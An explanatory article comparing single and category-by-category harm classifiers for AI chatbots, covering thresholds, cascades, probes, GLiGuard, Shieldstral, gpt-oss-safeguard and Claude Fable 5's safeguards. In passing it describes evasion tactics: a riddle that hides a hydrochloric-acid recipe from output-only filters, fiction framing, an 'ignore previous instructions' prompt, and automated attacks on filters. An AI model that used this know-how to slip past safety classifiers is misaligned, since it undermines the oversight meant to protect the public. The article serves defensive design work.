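# Single versus category-by-category classifiers for harmful AI content

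## How a harm filter works, and which of its parts can be single or separate

Companies that offer AI chatbots usually screen users' requests and the models' answers with a harm classifier, an automated system that scores each for harmful content. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks the main model for a restricted task or when the model produces something harmful.

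A developer can train one model that gives a single verdict, harmful or not, covering every kind of harm. This is a single, or monolithic, classifier. Or the developer can train a separate detector for each kind of harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm, and combine their verdicts. There is no short answer to which works better, partly because a filter has several parts, and a developer can make each one single or separate independently of the others.

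### The path of a message

When a user uploads a toxicology paper to Claude Opus 5.5 and asks for help adapting the paper's methods, the filter scores the request before the model starts writing. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, memory, web search results and content from connected services. The uploaded paper can therefore trigger the filter even if the typed question alone would not.

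A classifier that works at this point is called an input classifier. If its score stays under the cut-off, the main model starts to respond. The model may still decline, because developers also train models to refuse. Anthropic distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, though software developers receive the same stop code for both.

Next the filter scores the answer, often while the model is still producing it. An output classifier reads only the answer, while an exchange classifier reads it together with the request, which matters when a user hides the harm in a code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer reads like a fable unless the reader also has the riddle's clues, which reveal it as instructions for making hydrochloric acid.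 The paper's exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing answer in light of the prompt, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time.

The system then acts on the score. An unflagged message goes through, while Opus 5.5 handles a flagged one differently depending on the topic. A cybersecurity flag can send the request to the older Opus 4.8, a biology flag sends it to Opus 5, and an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets a refusal. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. The toxicology user would probably get an answer from Opus 5, with a notice that the model had switched. If the flag comes partway through an answer, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard the partial text.

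OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops streaming text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or resumes it. Accounts that pass certain risk thresholds may go on to a deeper automated review, and some of them may go on to a human review.

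Some filters only score content and leave someone else to decide what to do about it. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a service that returns moderation scores along with the generated text. OpenAI warns that the model still generates normally, so developers should check the scores before showing anyone the output.

### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier's raw output is usually a number, say between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score at which the classifier acts. Here is what an invented classifier might do with a million messages at one setting of the threshold:

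| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%. Even at these rates, more than half of the flags fall on harmless messages, because there are so many more of them. If the base rate were ten times lower, the same classifier would raise about eleven false alarms for every harmful message it caught.

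Real base rates are this low. Before release, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 would break its sexual content policy. These are rates of bad answers by the model, so they are only a rough guide to how many bad requests an input classifier receives. Still, the rate for sexual content is about eight times the rate for harassment, so a false-positive rate that is tolerable for sexual content could produce far more false alarms than correct detections for harassment.

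Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms, so developers can choose a target for one and accept the resulting level of the other. Cunningham and colleagues limited false alarms from their more accurate classifier by setting its threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For a classifier that takes less compute and only passes suspicious exchanges on for a second look, they targeted recall instead, setting the threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks. At that threshold, it also flagged about 10% of all traffic.

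Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic for refusal, so its false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. This figure can't be used to estimate recall, which requires a set of messages already known to be harmful.

Some developers deliberately block content that is probably harmless so that they miss less of the harmful content. Anthropic calls this content the "safety margin". It made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for earlier models, so a request now has to look very clearly safe to get through.

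### Four choices inside "one or many"

"Single" or "separate" could describe a filter's trained models, output scores, thresholds and actions, or written policies. The number of each can vary almost independently of the others.

Most literally, "single" or "separate" refers to the number of trained models. Anthropic describes distinct classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and a few other areas, and it can add one to a model without adding the rest. For example, Opus 5.5 has a classifier for requests about building frontier language models, and Opus 5 does not. But the number of classifiers is a poor guide to the compute they need when they are probes, which are very small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues put the compute for a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly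 8 billion for a small external classifier. Ten probes for ten harms would count as ten trained classifiers, but running them would take very little extra compute because they would all reuse computation the main model had already done.

A filter can report results for separate categories of harm without using a separate model for each category. WildGuard, an open classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. It doesn't name the category of harm, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard*. Meta's Llama Guard 3 names hazards from a list of fourteen, but Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* notes that its software returns no numerical score for them. The single moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026)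 returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category.

When a filter scores each category separately, a developer can set a different cut-off for each. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* includes a sample configuration that refuses anything OpenAI's model flags overall, then separately stops any conversation whose violence score exceeds 0.5, with a different message to the user. A developer can also use the same cut-off for every category. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) present a small model that scores fourteen categories of harm, and they use a cut-off of 0.5 for all of them.

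The action a filter takes can also differ by category, as with the fallbacks of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's billing differs too. It charges developers for a biology request that a classifier stops before any output, but not for a cybersecurity request stopped at the same point. Its stated reason is that it measures few false positives in biology. Strictness can also depend on the user, so a filter may have more settings than categories. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more conservative boundary on the model's behaviour for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

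The last part of a filter is its written policies, which define what counts as harmful. A developer builds a filter on a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with definitions. Anthropic calls the rules behind a classifier a "constitution". In the summer of 2026, it rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to exempt benign uses, then retrained the classifier on new data made from the new text.

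A single model can cover many policies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open classifier trained on data generated from 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. One model reads each prompt and gives one safety verdict, together with the policy category. A specialised classifier can also make distinctions within its subject. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four grades of use: prohibited use such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign use such as debugging. (Dual use means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.) Those classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware.

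### The main designs

The common designs are combinations of these choices.

| Design | Trained models | Output scores | Thresholds and actions | Written policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | One | One | One | One, for all harm |
| Multi-label classifier | One | One per category | Shared, or one per category | One taxonomy |
| Policy-conditioned classifier | One | One per policy it reads | Shared, or one per policy | As many as the developer writes |
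| Bank of detectors | One per category | One per category | Usually one per category | One per category |
| Cascade | Two or more, in sequence | At least one per stage | Early stages escalate, the last one acts | Shared, or different at each stage |

A binary classifier is the purest form of single classifier. A less familiar type, the policy-conditioned classifier, reads a written rule together with the content and judges whether the content breaks the rule, so in principle a developer can change the rule without retraining the model. GLiGuard comes close to this. Its input contains the names and descriptions of the harm categories alongside the message, and a developer can include or omit whole tasks. Whether such a model can handle a category that was not in its training data is a separate question, and Zaratiana and colleagues list tests on other sets of labels as future work.

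In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and one that uses more checks only what the first flagged. A cascade can be combined with the other designs, since each stage can be broad or narrow. Both stages in the final system of Cunningham and colleagues detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system averages the two scores to make its final decision. In OpenAI's cascade, a fast first stage determines only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then determines which part of the threat taxonomy the answer falls under, if any.

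A stage can also settle the easy cases by itself. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a three-stage pipeline, GuardChain, that runs from a simple pattern filter through a small classifier to a larger model. A stage blocks a prompt if its score is far enough above 0.5, allows it if the score is far enough below, and otherwise passes it to the next stage. The argument for chaining different kinds of model is that they fail on different prompts. In the paper's tests, only 23% of the errors of the two model families overlapped.

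The multi-label design causes the most confusion in arguments about single and separate filters. GLiGuard has one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and produces its fourteen harm scores in one pass. If a developer set a separate threshold for each score, the filter would have one set of weights but fourteen thresholds, so either side could cite it as an example of the design they favor.

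The rule that turns a model's outputs into a verdict can change its accuracy even when the weights stay fixed. Zaratiana and colleagues compared two such rules for classifying prompts with GLiGuard. One used only the model's overall safe-or-unsafe output. The other also counted a prompt as unsafe if the model flagged any harm category. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, the second rule raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it lowered F1 from 73.0 to 69.0 because the category outputs caused more false alarms on borderline prompts. The average over five benchmarks rose only from 87.0 to 87.7. Both rules used the same model, so it would be wrong to attribute these differences to having one classifier or many.

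An argument for separate classifiers can therefore be sound against one kind of single design and irrelevant to another. If the concern is that biology calls for more caution than harassment, the developer can set different thresholds in one multi-label model without training a second model. If the concern is that learning about harassment makes a model worse at recognising dangerous virology, different thresholds do not help and the developer needs separate weights. Product documentation does not always show which kind of separation a company uses. A refusal labelled "cyber" would look the same whether the label came from a dedicated model or from one output of a shared model.

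The designs differ on five questions. Does a detector trained on one kind of harm catch more of it than a general classifier does? How many harmless messages does the filter block when all its detectors are running? What happens to harm that fits no category? Can a filter that divides harm by topic catch a request whose parts look acceptable separately but are harmful together? How much work does it take to keep the filter current as attacks, policies and the main models change?

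## The case for one classifier

People who want to misuse a chatbot for different purposes often write in similar ways. A user who wants ransomware and one who wants a nerve agent might both claim to be writing a novel, tell the model to ignore its rules or ask how to avoid getting caught. A single classifier can learn these signs from thousands of fraud requests and then recognise them in a request about poison. A classifier trained only on poison requests usually has far fewer examples to learn them from.

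Pooling examples from every category to train one classifier matters most for rare harms. Suppose a developer has 50,000 labelled examples of harassment and 300 about radiological weapons. A classifier trained only on the 300 would have to learn from them what evasive phrasing looks like, how people use fiction as a cover, and how a question about a weapon differs from one about hospital equipment. A classifier trained on both sets can learn most of the general patterns from the harassment examples, so it needs the 300 only to learn what is specific to radiological weapons.

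A single model is also cheaper to run, at least when the alternative is several full-sized detectors. Ten of those would each have to read the whole message, while a single model reads it once. (The saving mostly disappears if the detectors are probes.)

The final argument is that a single classifier can catch harm that falls between categories. Suppose a user asks for messages that would push a former partner towards self-harm. A harassment detector might score the request at 0.4 because the messages contain no insults, and a self-harm detector might do the same because nobody in the conversation is describing their own distress. If each flags only requests that score at least 0.5, this one gets through. A classifier that judges harm overall can add the two partial signals together. This advantage comes from having a single verdict, so a multi-label classifier can have the same gap, despite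 using a single set of weights, if it flags a message only when some category crosses its cut-off.

### The older single models

Later classifiers have followed three designs from 2022 to 2024, all of which are still in use. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is the multi-label one. It is still free, and OpenAI currently lists thirteen categories, six of which also cover images. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns developers that they may then need to adjust any cut-offs based on category scores.

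Meta's Llama Guard is a language model. According to *Llama Guard*, each call puts the message into a template that lists the fourteen hazards, and the model writes "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The latest version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and also reads images, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, gives yes-or-no verdicts without categories.

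Both now serve mainly as baselines in papers about newer classifiers. When Zaratiana and colleagues compared published guard models, WildGuard averaged an F1 of 88.0 on harmful prompts and 82.4 on harmful responses, against 82.5 and 70.8 for Llama Guard 4. WildGuard's training data was also used to train GLiGuard.

### GLiGuard: many scores from one pass

In May 2026, the company Fastino Labs released GLiGuard, a model with only 0.3 billion parameters. It is an encoder, a type of model that reads its whole input at once and produces scores instead of writing text.

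GLiGuard scores the 14 categories of harm and also predicts whether the text is safe, whether a response is a refusal, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies the user has tried. The encoder processes the labels together with the message, so its representation of a label such as "self-harm and suicide" depends on the message. A small network shared by all labels then turns each representation into a score.

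For the safe-or-unsafe task, GLiGuard picks the label with the higher score. For harm categories and jailbreak strategies, it scores each label independently, including a "benign" label in each task, and selects every label that reaches 0.5. If none does, it selects the highest-scoring label, so a category with a score of 0.4 can still trigger a flag if "benign" scored lower. This helps it catch some harmful content that doesn't clearly fit any one category.

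Fixed rules then combine the outputs. In the full design, they label a prompt unsafe if the model detects any harm category or jailbreak strategy, and a response safe if the model detects a refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues left the jailbreak rule out of their main results because it caused too many false alarms. It lowered the average F1 on prompts from 87.7 to 87.3, though it raised the score on SimpleSafetyTests to 98.7.

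GLiGuard averaged 87.7 on prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best model tested, which has 7 billion parameters. On responses, it averaged 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the best model, Qwen3Guard-Gen with 8 billion parameters. GLiGuard's scores varied widely between benchmarks, from 99.0 on the prompts of HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing attacks, to 74.3 on the responses of XSTest, which includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous. Gaps of a point or two between models probably mean little because some of the benchmark labels are doubtful, such as one dataset's labeling of a request to find a hit man as safe.

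GLiGuard is also fast, taking 26 milliseconds on one data-centre GPU to score a 64-token message, against 426 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Each extra category adds a few tokens of input and one run of the small scoring network. But GLiGuard is fast mostly because it is small and doesn't generate text, and a bank of small encoders would have the same advantages. Ten copies of GLiGuard running one after another would take about 260 milliseconds on the same message, still less than the one larger model. The speed of a single pass is therefore a weaker argument against small specialised detectors than against large ones.

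GLiGuard shows less about pooling than its many outputs might suggest. All its training text came from WildGuard's training set, and Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the unsafe items with harm categories and jailbreak strategies. They pooled several tasks on one dataset, but they didn't train a version without the extra tasks to see whether learning them improved the safety output. Their tests of rules for combining the outputs do show that the outputs make different mistakes. On HarmBench, counting the harm categories as well as the safety output raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0, so the category output caught prompts that the safety output had missed, even though both came from the same pass through the same weights.

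The model's errors suggest that it learned stylistic signals that apply across topics and kinds of harm, but such signals can also appear in harmless messages. The model flagged a request that began with an instruction to ignore all previous ones, although the user only wanted a reply in the role of an experienced marketer. It also missed a request about exploiting a software vulnerability, which the user had presented as part of a plan for a cyberpunk novel.

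### Shieldstral: one question for every dataset

Pooling data from different sources is harder than pooling tasks, because the sources use different definitions of harm. One dataset labels posts only as toxic or not toxic. Another has fifteen kinds of hate and harassment, and a third puts every crime under one heading. A developer who wants to train one conventional classifier on all of them must choose a single list of categories and make every dataset's labels fit it.

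Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, avoid this choice by moving the category out of the label and into the input. Their model, from the French company Mistral, is sold as a "3B" model and has 3.8 billion parameters according to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026). It only ever answers one yes-or-no question about one piece of content. The input has three parts:

- An instruction describes the setting and how strict to be.
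- A query states the concern, for example "Does this content promote violence?"
- A document contains the prompt, response or image to judge.

The model reads all of this once and produces raw scores for "yes" and "no" as its next word. The safety score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

where *z* is the raw score of each word. If "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets −1, then *s* is about 0.95, and the content is over the default threshold of 0.5.

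A threat to burn down someone's house, labeled as violence in one dataset, becomes several training examples. The answer is yes to "Is this message unsafe?" and "Does this content promote violence?", and no to a question about sexual content. A post from the dataset with only toxic and non-toxic labels becomes a question about toxicity. Both datasets can then be used to train the same skill of comparing text with a stated concern, without converting either dataset's categories to the other's.

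When data sources differ in strictness, the instruction specifies which standard to apply. The standard is strict for data about jailbreaks and lenient for data about the general quality of responses. If one source labels borderline insults as harmful and another doesn't, the model can learn both standards without the labels contradicting each other.

The "no" examples are the riskiest part of this conversion. A dataset without labels for privacy violations will still contain some, and treating every missing label as a "no" would teach the model to overlook them. Calvi and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model check the labels, overall and for each category, and removing examples where it disagreed.

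The training data consisted of 45.2 million text examples from open datasets, 4.5 million examples with images and 4.4 million generated examples. A language model produced the generated examples by rewriting harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one, such as physical violence but not kidnapping. Each rewritten text served as a "yes" for the first category and a "no" for the second, which was meant to stop the classifier from answering "yes" to any question about anything that looked harmful.

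On text benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9, the same as a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model from OpenAI. On image benchmarks, it averaged 83.8, compared with 77.6 for the next best model.

A second set of tests gave more informative results. It used 52 narrow categories that the team had designed separately from the training categories. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and Aegis 2.0 is an ordinary safety benchmark.

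| Training | Precision, narrow categories | Recall, narrow categories | F1, narrow categories | F1, Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

Pooling the public datasets gave the model some ability to apply questions it had never seen, but it still missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated data corrected most of this weakness but made the model slightly worse on the ordinary benchmark. To avoid this tradeoff, the team blended the weights of the two trained versions with those of a general-purpose model. The best current example of a single classifier is therefore a merger of models with different training.

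Shieldstral's results are good evidence that one small model can handle many definitions of harm, but they don't show whether a pooled model beats separate ones. The table doesn't include that comparison, which would have required training a separate detector on each category's share of the data and comparing them with the pooled model. The models that Shieldstral matched or beat on the public benchmarks were also nearly all single classifiers.

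### One set of weights, many written rules

The strongest case for one model is now the policy-conditioned classifier, such as Shieldstral. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that there is no correct list of categories to build into the weights, because the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can download in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, takes this further. It reads a whole written policy, writes out its reasoning about the content and then gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the usual way of training a classifier, in which the model isn't given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. The open models follow an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching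 the judgements of human experts. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute.

Once a single classifier has been trained, developers can sometimes extend it to a new concern by writing a new policy. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers that run on the existing model. A set of category-by-category classifiers would have needed a new classifier, or at least new training.

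Such a model can apply only a limited number of rules at once. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends policies of about 400 to 600 tokens, and says that adding more policies to the same prompt slightly but meaningfully reduces accuracy. In *SafePyramid* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues found much larger losses on harder policies. They gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of roughly 16 to 33 rules each, and counted how often a model named exactly the rules the conversation broke.

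| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, exact matches | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same kinds of rules in an invented framework | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This measure is harsh because the average conversation broke five to seven rules, and a filter can block it after finding one. For the right-hand column, the researchers had also picked out the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. Still, the model judged single rules far better than it combined them. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, scored 35.3% on rules with exceptions when it read the whole policy, so part of the problem is the size of the classifier.

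Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* likewise recommends one policy per query. In a worked example from Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a message containing an insult and a vague threat goes through the model three times, scoring 0.007 for hate speech, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats. A developer can instead list all the concerns in the instruction and ask a single broad question, but then gets only one score. Policy-conditioned models therefore keep the advantage of pooled training but lose some of the advantage of a single pass. A developer with thirty rules may run the same model thirty times, much as they would run thirty separate detectors.

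*LPG* (2026), a paper on faster policy-reading classifiers, found that models ran more than ten times slower when they wrote out their reasoning. Shieldstral avoids this delay by answering in one word, but loses some accuracy. On the test with 52 narrow categories, it scored 91.3, against 94.1 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

It is also unclear how well a classifier trained to apply written rules can apply rules it was not trained on. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding one benchmark's training policies to its classifier's data raised the score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but brought only minor gains on two others. Shieldstral's result on new categories looks better, but ten of the twelve broad groups in its test had rough counterparts in its training data, and a newly worded rule about a familiar harm is easier to apply than a rule about an unfamiliar one.

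### Rare harms can disappear in the average

The main objection to pooling is that training rewards the average. Normally a classifier learns by reducing its total error over all examples, and a category with few examples contributes very little to the total. Take an invented training set with 100,000 harmful requests, of which 100 are about engineering pathogens, and two models that training could produce:

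| | Examples | Model A catches | Model B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common harms | 99,900 | 94,905 (95%) | 95,904 (96%) |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 90 (90%) | 10 (10%) |
| All | 100,000 | 94,995 (95.0%) | 95,914 (95.9%) |

Model B has the better total, so training favours it, and so would a benchmark that reports only overall recall. Yet it misses 90 of the 100 requests that the developer cares about most. (Real training penalises wrong probabilities instead of counting misses, but the penalties add up in the same way.)

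A pooled model doesn't have to end up like model B. If it is large enough and the categories share useful signals, it can catch 96% of the common harms and 90% of the rare one. The objection is that when a pooled model falls short of this, the average barely shows it.

OpenAI's figures for its moderation model are consistent with the worry that training can neglect narrower categories. OpenAI scored each category on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, with a maximum of 1. The model got 0.950 for sexual content but 0.872 for sexual content involving minors, and 0.841 for self-harm but 0.673 for instructions for self-harm. All seven narrower categories scored below the broad category they belong to. This doesn't prove that training neglected them, because the measure also tends to be lower when a category is rare in the test set, and some narrow categories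 may be harder to classify.

Shieldstral's category results are more reassuring. Its F1 on weapons of mass destruction was 93.6, above its overall average on the test. But the test's categories were roughly balanced, and the model mostly had to distinguish text about these weapons from text about conventional ones. The test didn't measure whether it could find a few expert questions among millions of ordinary biology questions. The clearest failure hidden by Shieldstral's averages is in Indonesian, where its F1 on prompts was 55.5, compared with 91.4 in English. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78.5 in Indonesian.

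A developer can do a lot about this without splitting the model. One remedy is to give some mistakes more weight in training. In the example, model B catches 999 more common requests than model A but 80 fewer pathogen requests, so model A scores better if each missed pathogen request counts as more than about 12.5 ordinary misses. Repeating the rare examples in the training data or generating more of them has a similar effect.

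A lower threshold for the rare category can also help if the model scores that category separately. If model B scored 60 of the 90 missed requests between 0.2 and 0.5, lowering the pathogen threshold to 0.2 would raise recall from 10% to 70%, but it would also cause more false alarms in biology. A purely binary classifier has no separate pathogen score to adjust, so the objection applies most strongly to that design.

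If the model scores the other 30 requests like biology homework, no threshold will separate them from it. The model then has to learn more about biology, and a written rule may not be enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says the model was trained without any additional biological or cybersecurity data, so on those subjects it depends on what the underlying model had already learned. OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. But few developers will have that many real examples of the rarest dangers.

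## The case for a separate detector for each danger

The case for separate detectors rests on the differences between dangers. Missing an insult may upset someone, while missing a request for help with spreading a pathogen could lead to thousands of deaths. Dangers also differ in who can tell a harmful request from a harmless one, what the training examples look like, how the filter should respond, and which users have a good reason to be exempt.

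### What a miss costs

Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. If the filter flags it, there is a 1 − *p* chance that this was a false alarm, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p \cdot C_{miss} > (1-p) \cdot C_{false}$$

which rearranges to

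$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

The right-hand side is the best threshold. If missing a harassing message is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If missing a pathogen request is 999 times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001. The developer only has to estimate how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The rule assumes that a correct flag prevents the harm completely and has no downsides.

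Now take 1,000 requests that might be harassment and 1,000 that might be about pathogens, and suppose that every one of them has a 2% chance of being harmful. Each group then contains about 20 harmful requests and 980 harmless ones. With a false alarm costing 1, the totals are:

| | Let all 1,000 through | Flag all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harassment | 20 × 9 = 180 | 980 |
| Possible pathogen requests | 20 × 999 = 19,980 | 980 |

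Letting the harassment group through and flagging the pathogen group gives the lowest total, 1,160. Whatever its threshold, a filter that uses only the score must treat all 2,000 requests alike, because each scores 0.02. Its total is 1,960 if it flags them all and 20,160 if it flags none.

This argument counts against a single score but not against a multi-label classifier. One model with one set of weights also reaches 1,160 if it uses a threshold of 0.1 for its harassment score and 0.001 for its pathogen score.

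Even a binary classifier can apply a different standard to each danger if the developer weights its training examples accordingly. Suppose each harmful harassment example counts 9 times as much as a harmless example, and each harmful pathogen example 999 times as much. An ideally trained model would then score the harassment group at about 0.16 and the pathogen group at about 0.95, and an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would separate them. But the developer must retrain the model to change either weight. The score also doesn't show why the model flagged a request, so the filter can't choose a response to suit the danger.

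The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and raw scores usually aren't, because training sets contain a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. If half the training examples are harmful but only one real request in 1,000 is, a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%, well below the threshold for harassment. The correction needed depends on the base rate, which differs between categories, so two dangers could need different cut-offs on the raw score even if each kind of mistake is equally serious for both.

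Checking a threshold as low as 0.001 is also hard, because only about ten of every 10,000 requests with that probability are harmful, and someone has to recognise them. This may be why developers often start from a tolerable number of false alarms instead, as Cunningham and colleagues did. The cost rule still helps in deciding which categories should be allowed more false alarms.

### Claude Fable 5's set of detectors

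If separate thresholds don't require separate models, the argument for them has to come from what each detector needs to learn. Probably the fullest public example of a filter divided by danger is the one for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company lifted the safeguards on Mythos 5 in some areas and restricted it to a small group of users, while Fable 5 is for everyone.

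Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Another classifier covers frontier AI development. In the model's system card, a report on its testing and safeguards, Anthropic (2026) explains that these supplement an older classifier for chemical and biological weapons, which it already used on all its recent frontier models.

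Fable 5 therefore has two filters for biology, with different aims. The older one blocks a small set of weapons requests. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic wasn't trying to stop every misuse and wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" ones. The main concern is someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known weapon.

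The newer filter is aimed at well-resourced teams that might use the model to design new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't yet replace the few world-class specialists such a project would need, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. To keep research-level help from these teams, the filter has to catch requests that never mention weapons. For example, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict if the shell of a modified virus would assemble correctly. Gene therapy researchers need such predictions, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need them too. At launch, the filter caught most requests related to biology and chemistry.

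A developer needs specialists to draw these lines. Most people can recognise an insult, but few can tell whether a step in a virology protocol is routine. Even experts averaged only 22% on one multiple-choice virology test that Anthropic uses to evaluate its models, while Mythos 5 scored 56%. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them.

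The cybersecurity classifier needed a special kind of training data. Anthropic started with a set of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then added attacks generated by automated systems that tried to get past the filter. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because these tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

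In a test called ExploitBench, the model had up to 300 turns to build an attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A classifier trained mostly on single questions and answers might miss an attack that develops this gradually. Every task in the test was an attack, so the result doesn't show how often the safeguards flag harmless work.

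Distillation has even less in common with the other dangers. A request to explain a proof step by step is harmless on its own. It becomes part of a distillation attempt when somebody collects thousands of such answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillers working on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. A general classifier for harmful content would find nothing in most of these messages, because the evidence is largely in the pattern of use.

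None of this proves that the weights have to be separate. A large enough model could learn from virology questions, long coding sessions and distillation attempts, and it might recognise disguised requests better for having seen all of them. The practical reason to train separately is that the cybersecurity team can fill its training set with long coding sessions without risking making the biology filter worse at judging short questions.

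Anthropic does not specify in its account of these safeguards whether the detectors share weights. The cyber filter combines the verdicts of a probe and a trained language-model classifier. In a contest that paid people to break similar safeguards on the older Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reused the classifier but trained a new probe for that model. The classifier can therefore serve several main models, while each probe works with only one. It remains unclear whether the biology filter has its own classifier or uses another output of the same one. Anthropic's account also omits the thresholds and any estimates of the tradeoffs behind them. Fable 5 is good evidence that a leading developer wants separate categories and responses, but it doesn't settle whether the detectors should have separate weights.

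### What happens when a classifier fires

At launch, a request that set off one of the new classifiers in Claude's web, desktop or mobile apps went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice naming the model that had answered. When a developer's request to Fable 5 sets off a classifier through the API, the interface for connecting a model to other software, Anthropic blocks it by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can write code to retry with another model or have Anthropic's servers switch automatically.

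Falling back to a weaker model changes both losses in the threshold rule. After a false alarm, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. A correct flag prevents only the harm that Fable 5 could do and the weaker model could not.

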